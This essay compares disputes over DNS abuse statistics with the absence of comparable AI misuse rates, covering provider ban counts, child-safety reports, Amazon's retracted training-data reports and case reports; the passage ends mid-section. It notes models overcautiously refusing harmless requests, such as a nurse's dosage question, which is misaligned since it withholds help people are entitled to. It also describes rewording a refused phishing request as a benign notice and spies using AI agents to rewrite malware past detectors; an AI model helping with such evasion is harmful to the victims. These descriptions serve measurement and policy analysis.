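# Measuring misuse rates across AI providers: lessons from disputes over DNS abuse figures

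## Domain names, blocklists and the demand for an AI misuse rate

A misuse rate is the number of cases in which people use a service to cause or prepare harm, divided by a measure of the service's total use over the same stated period. AI providers are companies that give others access to an AI model through an app, a programming interface (API) or downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). There is no agreed misuse rate for these providers, and no figure settles whose models criminals use most.

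The domain name industry has misuse figures, and has argued over them for most of the past decade. The domain name system (DNS) is the internet's directory, which turns names such as example.com into the addresses of machines. Criminals buy thousands of names for fake bank pages and similar frauds, and outsiders count those names. The consulting firm Interisle (2026) counted 85 million new names in 2025 under generic endings such as .com, .top and .shop, as opposed to national endings such as .de. By 18 May 2026, about 8.5 million of them (10%) had appeared on blocklists, the lists of dangerous names that browsers and networks use to protect their users. Interisle regards 10% as a minimum, since blocklists miss some dangerous names. At one company that sells names, 88% of the year's new registrations ended up on a blocklist, and nobody can yet give a comparable figure for an AI provider.

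### One phishing domain, from purchase to suspension

ICANN is the non-profit body whose contracts bind the companies that run and sell generic domain endings. Its guidance to those companies, *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement*, includes a hypothetical case. A credit union discovers a six-day-old domain name that combines the word "login" with the credit union's name, and a page at that address collects members' passwords.

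The buyer got the name from a registrar, a company that sells names to the public. The registrar passed the order to the registry, the company that runs the ending and keeps the master record of every name under it. The registrar knows more about the buyer. It has the contact details (possibly false), the payment, the age of the account and whatever else the account bought that day. The registry sees the sales of all registrars under its ending, so it can spot a pattern that no single registrar would notice. Some registries screen names at this point. Those for .eu, .nl and .be run machine-learning systems over new registrations, according to *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study that ICANN coordinated.

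The buyer also needs a web host to store the page. The host can read and delete the files, but outsiders may have trouble identifying it because many buyers put a relay service such as Cloudflare in front. The directory then shows only the relay's address. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) examined 1.52 million domains that security tools first flagged between January and May 2026. Cloudflare owned eight of the ten addresses that served the most attacker-created domains.

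After the buyer sends out the link, blocklist makers can find it through spam filters, decoy systems and reports from the public. Once they list the name, browsers, email services and network operators that use the list stop their users from reaching it, but the blocklist makers have no control over the name itself.

Estimates of how long it takes to blocklist a malicious domain after its registration differ. Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, traced 690,502 phishing domains and found a median of 16.3 days for those that criminals had registered for phishing. Mashood and Nabeel found a median of 60 days, with only 7.4% flagged within a day. Part of the gap comes from differences in the samples. Mashood and Nabeel covered malicious domains of every kind and treated nearly all those under three years old as registered by attackers, so a legitimate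 site hacked in its second year lengthens their median. Neither figure measures how long victims were exposed, because some attackers leave a domain idle for months before using it.

In ICANN's example, the credit union sends the registry a screenshot through a web form without waiting for a blocklist. The registry's staff review it within two business days, decide that the name is used for phishing, and send the evidence to the registrar with a deadline. The registrar applies a status code called clientHold, which takes the name out of the directory. The page may still be on the host's machine, but nobody can reach it by that name. The registry could have done the same with a code of its own. ICANN adds that the timings in its examples are illustrative and not binding. Practice is slower. Lim and colleagues found that phishing domains stayed reachable for an average of 11.5 days after a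 blocklist had listed them.

A second invented case shows why registrars hesitate to suspend a domain. A phishing page sits in one franchisee's section of a car dealer's three-year-old site. The registrar can only switch off the whole domain, which would also take down the dealer's email and every other franchisee's pages, so it writes to the dealer and asks for the page to be removed. Cases like this are the reason for distinguishing between a malicious registration, which is a name someone registered in order to do harm, and a compromised domain, which belongs to an innocent owner. The registrar is responsible for dealing with malicious registrations, but the owner or web host is usually the better contact for a compromised domain.

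ICANN cannot take down the page or the name. Its compliance department receives complaints, demands records from the registrar or registry, and can ultimately terminate the contract that the company needs to sell names under generic endings or run those endings. But *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing paper from the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), through which governments advise ICANN, records the ICANN board's admission that the department can see abuse only in its own cases and "not over the entire DNS market".

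### How the counting developed

ICANN started its Domain Abuse Activity Reporting system (DAAR) in 2017. DAAR matched registries' published lists of active domain names against commercial and public blocklists, and produced monthly reports on phishing, malware, spam and botnets (networks of infected machines under a criminal's control). ICANN's *Domain Abuse Activity Reporting* describes the system as meant to show which top-level domains threats were concentrated in, not how quickly anyone dealt with them. Most of DAAR's sources did not separate domains registered for abuse from legitimate domains that had been compromised.

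In 2019 a group of companies that included the registrars GoDaddy, Tucows and Namecheap adopted a voluntary framework with five categories of DNS abuse: malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to a false site), and spam when it delivers any of the other four. Contract amendments that ICANN's board approved in January 2024 made the same five categories binding, though many people still want a wider definition. Since 5 April 2024 a registrar that has "actionable evidence" of DNS abuse must promptly act to stop or disrupt it. A registry must do the same, or at least refer the matter to the registrar. Earlier contracts required registrars to respond to complaints but didn't clearly say how.

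In the two years that followed, ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations, which led to action against more than 25,000 names, according to *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, a summary of ICANN's figures by the registrar NiceNIC. That is a tiny number compared with the 8.5 million listed names from 2025 alone. Dividing one by the other would not give an enforcement rate, because registrars also suspend names without prompting from ICANN, but the comparison shows why complaints alone are a poor basis for measuring abuse.

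Three projects now do the measuring.

ICANN's own system for measuring DNS abuse is Domain Metrica, which it announced in February 2024 and opened late that year, first to registries and registrars and then to anyone with an ICANN account. It replaced DAAR, which ICANN retired in September 2025. Domain Metrica relies on blocklists compiled by others and does not detect abuse itself. Registries and registrars can look up which of their own names have been reported, while other users see only totals. ICANN (2025) warned users that the ranking of top-level domains changes with the choice of blocklists and the length of the period. CADE's *ICANN adds uptime tracking to Domain Metrica* describes a newer feature that estimates how long a reported name remains reachable.

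The second project belongs to the NetBeacon Institute. Public Interest Registry, which operates .org, founded the institute in 2021 as the DNS Abuse Institute. A research group called KOR Labs does the work, using four source lists and covering only phishing and malware. The institute says it prefers reliable evidence to full coverage.

Interisle, the third, instead draws on seven sources and includes names that blocklist makers judged dangerous without saying why. It counts almost forty times as many domains as NetBeacon.

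All three depend on lists compiled for another purpose. The DNS Abuse Institute's *Why do different DNS Abuse measurement projects result in different numbers?* (2024) points out that blocklists exist to protect networks, and that a wrong entry does less damage there than switching off somebody's domain would.

### One misuse of an AI model

Suppose the buyer of the credit union name had asked an AI model to write the email and the login page. The buyer would first open an account, giving the provider an email address and perhaps a phone number or a payment card, and then type a prompt. Commercial models generally refuse an explicit request for a phishing page, so a careful buyer would ask for a friendly notice telling members to confirm their login after a system upgrade. The credit union's own staff might want exactly the same text.

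A provider's detector may examine the prompt, the answer or both. It is typically a classifier, a program that scores text for signs of abuse, and human reviewers may look at what it flags. The detector can stop the exchange, or let it continue and mark the account for review. The model may also refuse on its own. If none of this happens, the buyer gets a good email, and the exchange appears in the provider's records as a customer's question about banking.

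The AI provider does not see the harm take place. A mail service carries the message, a web host holds the page, and a member of the credit union types in a password. The people who do see the harm, from the blocklist maker to the police, have the text but usually cannot tell which model wrote it, or whether any model did. Someone can connect the harm to a model if, for example, police seize the buyer's computer or the provider's investigators find the text of a known phishing page in their own logs, but most cases offer no such evidence.

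If the buyer instead used another company's app built on the model, the provider may know the company but not the person. Some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations. If the buyer downloads a model's weights and runs them at home, the provider can't see how the model is used.

### What outsiders can see

A malicious domain has to be public to work, because the victim's browser must find its name in a directory that anyone can consult. Some phishers show a harmless page to visitors from locations that detection systems commonly use, as Lim and colleagues note, but the name remains public, along with its registrar and usually its registration date. A misused AI conversation doesn't have to be public, and normally only the user and the provider see it.

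| | Phishing domain | Misused AI conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the customer | Registrar | AI provider, or the company whose app the customer uses |
| Who sees the preparation | Web host | AI provider, if it keeps records |
| Who can detect the abuse | Blocklist makers, security firms, researchers, victims, registrar, registry | AI provider, sometimes the app company |
| Who can stop it | Registrar, registry, web host; browsers and email services for their own users | AI provider or app company |
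| Who sees the harm | Victims, their banks, blocklist makers | The same people, usually without knowing that a model played a part |
| Who knows the total volume of use | Anyone: ICANN publishes the number of names each registrar holds | AI provider |

Blocklists exist because networks need them for defence. A list of harmful AI conversations would give a network nothing to block, so there is no trade in such lists that researchers could use to calculate a misuse rate. Interisle works entirely from data that anyone can download or buy, so a registrar who dislikes the result can redo the count. Outsiders have no comparable way to check an AI provider's numbers.

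Domain name data is open partly because of ICANN, however. Its contracts require registries and registrars to make basic registration data available, and ICANN itself publishes each registrar's transactions. Much of this information is missing for country-code domains, which fall outside those contracts and make up more than a third of all names, so Interisle leaves them out of its study. Even for domain names, then, the public can count only where someone had the power to require disclosure.

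### Who wants a rate, and for what

Regulators would use a misuse rate to decide which companies to examine first. ICANN intends to do this with registrars and registries. Its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), a plan it put to them that year, would pick companies for review from a ranking by abuse indicators, then check whether their position improves over the next two quarters. A body that supervises AI providers with a small staff must also decide where to begin. A rough ranking may be enough for that, provided the errors do not all fall on the same company.

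Researchers need more from the data because they want to know what makes misuse rise or fall. They have made some progress with domain names. Nosyk and colleagues compared registrars and domain endings on 73 features and found that each dollar off the registration fee was associated with 49% more malicious phishing domains. Registrars that let customers register names or open accounts through an API had 401% more. These are associations, and registrars that offer an API may differ from others in ways the model does not capture. Researchers cannot run even this analysis on AI providers, for instance to learn whether free accounts attract more misuse or identity checks deter it, unless each company counts misuse the same way.

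Customers choosing an AI supplier, such as a bank or a school district, want some evidence that the supplier notices abuse. A misuse rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a low rate may mean either that there is little misuse or that the supplier isn't looking hard for it.

AI providers themselves might gain the most from a misuse rate measured across companies. A company that tightens its rules and then sees fewer flagged accounts cannot tell whether the offenders gave up or went to a competitor. Domain name companies face the same problem. Freenom, which gave away names under .tk and several other national endings, stopped doing so in 2023, and phishing under its endings declined. Lim and colleagues found that phishing under China's .cn rose at the same time, but Freenom would have seen only the decline in its own records.

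## What AI providers publish about misuse

AI providers publish misuse figures as counts. As of late 2026, anyone can look up how many accounts Anthropic banned, how many reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) OpenAI filed, and how a Russian espionage group used Anthropic's model Claude against hotel guests. None of these figures comes with a measure of total use, so outsiders cannot calculate a misuse rate from them.

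The broadest review of such disclosures is Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which assessed 13 organisations using more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. Partnership on AI is a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups. Its reviewers judged that the leading companies had made significant progress in sharing how people use their models, which is the denominator of a misuse rate. On the numerator, incidents and policy violations, they judged that the leading companies had made only moderate progress in reporting and the rest of the field limited progress. They also found that providers report CSAM, but that nobody knows how common other kinds of misuse are.

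Anthropic (2026) publishes enforcement figures every six months on its Transparency Hub, and OpenAI publishes child-safety figures on the same schedule on its *Trust & transparency* page. The latest numbers from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, come from a letter to the US Senate by Fernández (2026), its head of government affairs for the Americas. Amazon reports annually on the child sexual abuse material it finds. All four companies send their child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house whose CyberTipline collects tips and passes them to police. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* totals the reports from companies and the public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individual criminals and spies, and Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counts publicly known incidents.

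| Source | What it counts | Period | Total given alongside | How cases come to light | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11.4 million banned accounts | January–June 2026 | None | Anthropic's own detection | Anthropic, if the user appeals |
| Anthropic | 15,079 child-safety reports | January–June 2026 | None | Matching against known images; a classifier | NCMEC, for some files |
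| OpenAI | 126,597 child-safety reports | January–June 2026 | None | Not broken down | NCMEC, for some files |
| Fernández, for xAI | More than 127,000 child-safety reports | 1 January–22 April 2026 | None | xAI's own detection | NCMEC, for some files |
| Amazon | 1,098,047 suspected items in training data | 2025 | "Billions" of items scanned | Automatic matching against known images | Amazon staff, after filing |
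| NCMEC | 1.5 million AI-related reports, later cut to about 400,000 | 2025 | 21.3 million reports of all kinds | Companies and the public | NCMEC, for some files |
| Anthropic | Selected operations | December 2025–August 2026 | None | Anthropic's investigators | Other security teams, occasionally |
| AI Index | 362 incidents | 2025 | None | Mostly press reports | Database editors |

### Banned accounts

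Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). Its next three half-yearly figures were 690,000, 1.45 million and 11.4 million. Of these four figures, only the first two clearly count the same thing. For both periods, the only ground Anthropic gave for a ban was a breach of its Usage Policy. By January 2026 it had added breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use the service. The total can now include people who used Claude harmlessly from an unsupported country as well as people who used it to write ransomware.

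The wider grounds alone cannot explain the last jump, because they already applied to the 1.45 million. Anthropic does not say how many bans fall under each rule or why the number rose almost eightfold in six months. More misuse, more users, a new detector, a sweep of automated sign-ups or stricter enforcement of the regional rules could all have contributed. Even the fall from 1.1 million to 690,000, where the stated ground did not change, might reflect fewer users, fewer offenders or less searching for them. If Anthropic published the number of active accounts, readers could at least check whether the number of users fell.

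Appeals are the only way people outside Anthropic judge its bans, and Anthropic decides them itself. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000, or 10.6%. A year earlier they won about 1,000 out of 35,000, or 2.9%. The later bans may have contained more mistakes, or the reviewers may have become more lenient. Neither percentage is the share of all bans that were wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. Fraudsters with many accounts have little reason to appeal, and innocent people who rarely used Claude may not bother.

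The EU's Digital Services Act prescribes a common reporting template, which should make such counts easier to compare. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) follows the template, but it covers only certain features of Claude.ai, the company's consumer app. It also runs from May to December 2025, which doesn't match any of the half-year periods Anthropic uses in its own reporting.

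### Reports of child sexual abuse material

CSAM is the one kind of misuse that several AI providers report to the same outside body, because US law requires companies to report it once they know of it. Readers could use the figures to rank providers. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI filed more than eight times as many reports as Anthropic. xAI filed about 1,100 a day up to 22 April, compared with OpenAI's 700.

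However, the number of reports can exceed the number of users reported. OpenAI says it may file several reports about one user or one image, and its total includes supplements to earlier reports. xAI sent more than 135,000 reports in 2025. After NCMEC complained that they lacked detail, xAI resubmitted its reports on 28,255 users by 10 January 2026. If those users account for the whole year, xAI filed nearly five reports for each one. Fernández does not say whether the 127,000 reports for 2026 include the resubmitted ones. If they do, xAI's daily rate is overstated.

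The totals also depend on what each company looks for. Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued abuse images, 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar conduct, and the remaining 254 have no label. Without the classifier, Anthropic would have filed about 13% fewer reports and looked safer.

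Searching for child sexual abuse material is voluntary. NCMEC offers companies a list of 12.1 million hashes, which 78 companies had taken by the end of 2025. More than 2,000 companies are registered with the CyberTipline, but just over 300 sent any reports that year. Some of the others may have nothing to report, but they cannot be distinguished from companies that never checked.

Because products differ, a service that edits photographs will receive more illegal photographs than one that mostly handles text and code, even if their customers are equally law-abiding. Figures for companies with several businesses may also not separate out AI. The nearly 11 million reports Meta filed in 2025 cover the whole company, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), which summarises NCMEC's data on eight companies, has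 no separate figure for Meta's AI products.

The most defensible comparison is between one company's figures for the same months of different years. OpenAI filed about 75,000 reports with NCMEC in the first half of 2025 and 126,597 in the first half of 2026, so NCMEC had 69% more OpenAI reports to process. It is unknown whether a larger share of OpenAI's customers tried to exploit children, because OpenAI publishes neither the number of users behind the reports nor the number of images it scanned.

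### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

In 2025, one company made more AI-related reports than all others combined, and for half a year the public misunderstood what those reports were.

NCMEC began counting AI-related reports in January 2023. It received 4,700 that year and 67,000 in 2024. In July 2025, *The New York Times* reported 485,000 for the first half of 2025, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them. The press release for a Senate bill on abuse images in AI models cited the article as evidence of an alarming rise in AI-generated material.

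In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn writes that Amazon's number puzzled her for months. She had interviewed staff at NCMEC and at AI companies, and knew that the reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for quite different things: an image that a model had made, a text prompt asking for one, a known abuse photograph that a user had uploaded to a chatbot, or a known photograph in a training set. NCMEC had known about this since at least early 2025.

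Bloomberg reported the explanation at the end of January 2026, in a story The Star ran as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Before training its models, Amazon had scanned material from the public web for known abuse images, then removed and reported any matches. None of its reports concerned AI-generated images. At least 78% of the half-year's "AI-related" reports therefore did not involve misuse of an AI system.

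Many of the reports did not concern real abuse images. Pfefferkorn at first assumed in the letter that all 380,000 were known abuse images, but Bloomberg's story also quoted an Amazon spokesperson who said that the company deliberately scanned with an over-inclusive threshold, which produced a high percentage of false positives. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only the week before. In April, Amazon (2026) told the Senate that a human review of the whole year's 1,098,047 items had found 4,376 to be CSAM. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports, or 99.6%. Within nine months, the same series had been interpreted first as a large number of AI-generated images, then as a large number of real images in training data, and finally as a few thousand confirmed files.

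NCMEC also told the committee that police could act on none of the 1.1 million reports, because none identified a suspect or a place. The reports did not include the files or their hashes either. Amazon replied in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* that it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024. The common account is therefore correct that most of the year's AI-related reports came from Amazon scanning training data and were useless to investigators. The reports also included false positives, which made the problem worse.

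Amazon's low threshold suited the filter's original purpose, because wrongly rejecting a holiday photograph removes only one picture from a training set of billions of items. Amazon's mistake was to send the filter's raw output to a police tip line. Blocklists also contain errors that matter only when someone uses the lists as evidence.

The 4,376 confirmed files came from the public web, so they don't show how often Amazon's customers misused its models. Amazon says it knows of no case in which its models generated CSAM. The files are also a poor measure of CSAM on the web, because the number found depends on how much Amazon scanned. Amazon had reported 30,744 automatically detected items for 2024, and its count rose 36-fold in a year, but there is no reason to think that the web became 36 times worse. A competitor that trained on the same pages without scanning them would have reported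 nothing, and would have looked far better than Amazon in any table of reports by company.

### What remained after the retraction

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page originally gave 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025 and attributed 1.1 million of them to Amazon. NCMEC has since changed the total to "more than 400,000" and dropped the mention of Amazon. It gives no reason, but the fall is about the size of Amazon's retraction. In the new version the categories are:

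- more than 145,000 reports of users who put an abuse file into an AI tool without a text prompt
- more than 30,000 of users who uploaded a file and used prompts to try to generate abuse images
- more than 12,000 of abuse images that companies found in training data
- more than 7,000 of users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse images
- more than 3,000 of other uses, such as exploitation by chat
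- more than 200,000 in which NCMEC could not tell what part AI had played

NCMEC cannot classify about half of the corrected total. In its annual report, NCMEC counts 182,000 reports of people "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such images, but that figure is only possible if it includes the 145,000 cases of a file with no prompt. Some of those users may have wanted an altered image, and others something else.

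The corrected total already underlies a new misleading statistic. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) repeats a calculation by Childlight, a child-safety institute, that AI-related reports rose by more than 8,400% between 2023 and 2025. Childlight cautions that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge. They affect the 2023 baseline, because companies had no standard way to mark files as AI-generated until NCMEC added the option in October of that year.

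Companies also leave many AI-generated files unmarked. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, but the companies that sent the files had marked just over 11,000. The same reporting system thus overstated AI's role in counts of reports and understated it in counts of files.

The 2026 figures will be hard to compare with those for 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), Amazon's staff now review matches from the public web before the company reports them, and the reports include web addresses and the files. If Amazon continues to do this, its count should fall by more than 99% even if the web does not change. That decline will not show whether abuse elsewhere has fallen. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that searches for child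 sexual abuse images itself, found more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### Case reports

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covers seven kinds of harm, from fraud and surveillance to biological misuse. One case concerns a Russian espionage group that Anthropic links to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. The group broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels, redirected guests' traffic to its own servers and tried to install malware on guests' phones and computers. It also had AI agents check whether security products detected its tools and rewrite the tools until they were no longer detected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them connected with Ukraine or European defence.

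A single case like this proves that a kind of misuse happens and shows how. Such cases have shown that spies use chatbots for more than polishing emails. Other providers can also learn from a case what to search for in their own records, and outsiders can check parts of it, which they cannot do with a count of bans. Microsoft's security researchers, for example, published their own account of the hotel method in July 2026.

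Anthropic's case reports do not show how often the misuse they describe occurs. The company states that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel. Selecting for novelty can leave out common techniques, because a technique becomes less newsworthy as it spreads. If petty fraudsters widely adopted a method that one spy agency pioneered, the method might disappear from the reports. The same caution applies to the case reports that OpenAI and Google publish on misuse of their models.

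Some statements in providers' reports can be mistaken for measurements of misuse rates. Anthropic writes that most of the cyber operations it describes involved AI carrying out or coordinating the attack directly. But Anthropic selected those cases, and it was unlikely to include an ordinary criminal who asks Claude to fix a script. Anthropic also found none of its cyber cases on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and credits their safeguards. It may be right, but readers cannot tell how many people used those models or how closely investigators examined that use.

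A provider could make its case reports much more useful for measuring misuse by stating how many investigations it opened, how many confirmed misuse, and how it chose which cases to publish. Readers would then know whether eight published cases came from ten investigations or ten thousand.

### Incident databases

The AI Index reports 233 AI incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Incident databases collect events that somebody noticed, recognised as involving AI and wrote about, usually in the press. More harm would raise the count, but so would more journalists covering AI or database editors splitting one story into two entries.

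Many recorded incidents involve no misuse. They include self-driving cars hitting pedestrians and chatbots giving bad medical advice to people who asked in good faith. One entry may concern a single forged phone call and another a fraud with thousands of victims. The systems range from face recognition to image generators, so there is no common measure of use with which to calculate a rate. Nobody can reliably sort the entries by provider either, since the victim of a fake video seldom knows which company's model made it.

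The databases also miss most incidents. In 2025 NCMEC received more than 7,000 reports of people generating or possessing AI-made abuse images, nearly twenty times the number of incidents of all kinds in the AI Index.

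## Deciding what counts as misuse

Anthropic's bans, OpenAI's child-safety reports and the AI Index's incidents are not comparable, partly because each compiler chose a different kind of event to count. People in the domain name industry argued over the same kind of choice in summer 2026, after Interisle published its study of malicious registrations.

### The Interisle exchange

Interisle presented the study at an ICANN meeting in Seville and sent it to ICANN's board on 26 June. The study's best-known finding is that a tenth of the generic domain names created in 2025 were on blocklists by the following May. Interisle counted every new name that its sources listed, even if the list maker had not stated a type of abuse. ICANN's Domain Metrica uses the two largest of the same lists, Spamhaus and SURBL, but counts a name only if the list maker has tagged it as phishing, malware or a botnet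 control server.

Christian Dawson, who runs the i2Coalition, a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, objected in *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse*, published on CircleID, a website for essays by people in the industry. He accepted that counting everything on the blocklists is a fair way to estimate how much harmful activity uses domain names. But he argued that it is a poor way to judge registrars, because a registrar can do little except switch off a whole name or leave it on. A blocklist entry doesn't show whether a criminal registered the name, whether the evidence justified suspending it, whether suspension was the right remedy, or whether somebody had already dealt with the problem, all of which one would need to know to judge a registrar.

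Karen Rose and Greg Aaron, partners at Interisle, replied that they had never claimed registrars should suspend every name that appears on a list. They defended including untagged names, saying that list makers sort huge volumes of data in real time and do not always attach a label. Some names labeled only as "spam" lead to phishing or malware.

Rose and Aaron's larger complaint was that ICANN's definition of DNS abuse leaves out scams and fraud. ICANN's *Advisory* defines phishing as tricking a victim into revealing sensitive information, such as a password or account number. Someone who sends money to a fake investment site may reveal no such information, so the site can fall outside the definition even if the victim loses far more than a phishing victim would. Their example was FUNNULL, which supplied internet infrastructure to criminal groups in Southeast Asia. It registered perhaps a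 million domain names in 2025 and bought most of the names sold under some endings. Criminals used them for "pig butchering", in which a fraudster befriends the victim before proposing an investment. Victims in the United States alone lost hundreds of millions of dollars. FUNNULL kept registering names after the US government sanctioned it in May 2025.

FUNNULL is a good example of harm that a narrow count would understate, but a weaker one of harm that registrars had no duty to stop, because criminals also used its domain names for phishing, which their contracts already cover.

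Rose and Aaron also objected to judging registrars by how quickly they respond to complaints. By the time a registrar suspends a domain, the victims have usually lost their money and the criminals have bought more domains. The registrar also keeps the fee for the suspended domain. A registrar could therefore handle every complaint promptly and still keep selling to the same criminals.

Dawson answered again in CircleID's *The Question Isn’t Whether the Harm Is Real*. He pointed out that the unit of counting affects where policymakers look for solutions. A fraud ring operating through accounts on one social network may reach millions of people while using a single domain name, but a phishing gang with thousands of disposable names will look much larger even if it does less damage. He added that one cannot tell from a share of 10% or 20% whether registrars received usable reports or acted on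 them. In his view, registrars should answer for their existing duties, and anyone who wants to add to those duties should argue for that openly.

Neither side doubts that the harm is real, and Dawson called Interisle's work on bulk registrations useful. He had worried that the count would include legitimate services that give thousands of customers an address under one shared name. Interisle's method makes this a small problem, since about 98% of the listed names appeared to be malicious registrations, and the study covers only names created in 2025, which leaves out services that registered theirs earlier. Dawson did not raise the point again.

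Differences in detection explain at least part of the gap between Interisle's numbers and NetBeacon's, which has been attributed to their different objectives. Phishing falls within everyone's definition of DNS abuse, yet for November 2025 NetBeacon found 28,076 phishing domains and Interisle found 299,369.

The exchange did not settle whether ICANN's definition should be wider, or what can be inferred about a registrar from a count of its listed names. Dawson is right that such a count cannot show a breach of contract. It is still somewhat informative, because registrars sell to the same public under the same rules, and a company with 88% of its new names on blocklists is doing something most of its competitors are not. A contributor to an ICANN mailing list for ordinary internet users, who signs as karl (2026), compared blocklist entries to hearsay but thought they might help investigators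 choose which registrations to examine, which is a sensible use for a broad count.

### Who gains from a wide or a narrow definition

Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues (2022) gave the widest definition in the debate in *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse*, written for the European Commission. They included any harmful or illegal activity that uses domain names or the DNS protocol, which covers counterfeit goods, piracy and child sexual abuse material as well as phishing. They argued that the usual line between "technical" abuse and abusive content is hard to draw. For example, a fake bank page on a lookalike name misuses the domain name system, but it also infringes a trademark by copying the bank's logo, and its victims care about what they have lost whichever category it belongs to.

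Bayer and colleagues defined abuse broadly but treated responsibility separately, giving each company narrower duties. If a criminal registered the name, both the registrar and the web host should act, since a criminal who keeps either the name or the hosting can soon replace the other. If someone hacked a legitimate site, the site's operator or host should usually deal with it.

The German internet industry association eco, whose domain name forum has more than 140 member companies, objected to the definition. Its *Comment on the Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) warned that a fraudulent message sent through a messenger service would count as DNS abuse, and that someone might then demand that the registrar take the whole service offline. Bayer and colleagues did not recommend this, but eco also feared that officials would adopt their definition and ignore the division of duties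 that came with it. That worry was reasonable, because the EU was then drafting a cybersecurity law that used the term "DNS abuse" without defining it. CENTR, which represents Europe's national registries, also questioned the definition, according to the DNS Research Federation's *Moving past the definition deadlock to address DNS Abuse*.

Registries and registrars have an interest in a narrow definition, which gives them lower counts and fewer duties. How much they earn from abuse is disputed. The registrar EuroDNS argues in *ICANN 86* that investigating and dealing with abuse costs a registrar more than its thin margin on the registration fee, whereas Rose and Aaron stress that the registrar keeps the fee after a suspension. Both can be right, because a registrar that investigates may lose money on criminal customers, while one that doesn't investigate keeps their fees.

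Others favour a narrow definition for reasons other than cost. According to an article on CircleID, ICANN's non-commercial members campaigned for one because they worried that registrars with wider powers over content might suppress lawful speech.

Fraud victims, trademark owners, governments and firms that sell threat data gain from a wide definition of DNS abuse. Large online platforms may gain too, if counting domains leads policymakers to pay less attention to fraud on social networks. EuroDNS alleges, without naming the company, that a main sponsor of Interisle's report is a platform under investigation for profiting from fraudulent advertising. Readers have good reason to check who paid for a study, but outsiders can at least redo Interisle's count.

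On 10 August, ICANN's own researchers argued that analysts should report fraud, scams and other spam separately from the five contractual categories, according to CircleID's *DNS Abuse and Criminal Infrastructure*, by the consultant Andrew Campling. That would let registrars, police and researchers each use the part they need. However, analysts cannot separate cases if the people who found them did not record the type. Interisle explains that list makers do not tag scams because there are no standard categories for them. Similarly, ICANN's definition includes spam that delivers phishing or malware, but Domain Metrica cannot count such spam because the lists do not mark it.

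### Attempts, answers and harm

AI providers also need to decide which stage of misuse to count. In the credit union case, the buyer first asks a model for a phishing email, which is an attempt. The model may then write it, which is an answer. A member of the credit union may then type a password into the fake page and lose money, which is the harm. A provider can truthfully report any of the three as misuse, and the choice can reverse a ranking of providers.

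Suppose two providers each handle ten million conversations in a month:

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 400 |
| Refused or blocked | 900 | 200 |
| Answers given | 100 | 200 |
| Attempts per 10,000 conversations | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Answers per 10,000 conversations | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Provider A looks two and a half times worse than Provider B when we count attempts, but Provider B looks twice as bad when we count answers. Attempts show where people with bad intentions are going, which matters to police and researchers, but they are weak evidence about a provider's conduct because a company cannot fully control who signs up. Answers show what the provider's system supplied, so they are the fairer basis for comparing companies. Providers should publish both figures, and a comparison that can include only one should use answers.

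The public cares most about harm, but providers rarely learn of it. A rate based on the few known cases would mostly reflect how hard the police and the press had looked. Providers can list the harms they know of without calculating a rate.

Other bodies already separate some of these stages. ICANN's enforcement data separate allegations from complaints its staff find actionable, CircleID reports. NCMEC's corrected categories separate people who tried to generate abuse images from people who generated or possessed them, though its annual report combines the two.

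A refusal does not prove attempted misuse, because models also refuse harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about fatal doses. If each refusal counted as an attempt, an overcautious model would seem to have more dangerous users than other models. Reviewers therefore need to judge the requests themselves, or at least a sample of them. If a user rewords a refused request five times and then gets an answer, it is best to record one attempt and one answer. If a filter cuts off the reply before the user receives anything useful, the exchange counts only as an attempt.

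### Unclear purposes, tests and agents

The careful buyer in the credit union case asked for a notice that the credit union's own staff might have wanted, so it is impossible to tell from the text alone whether this was misuse. The same is true of much computer code. A program that tests passwords is useful to both a company's security team and an intruder.

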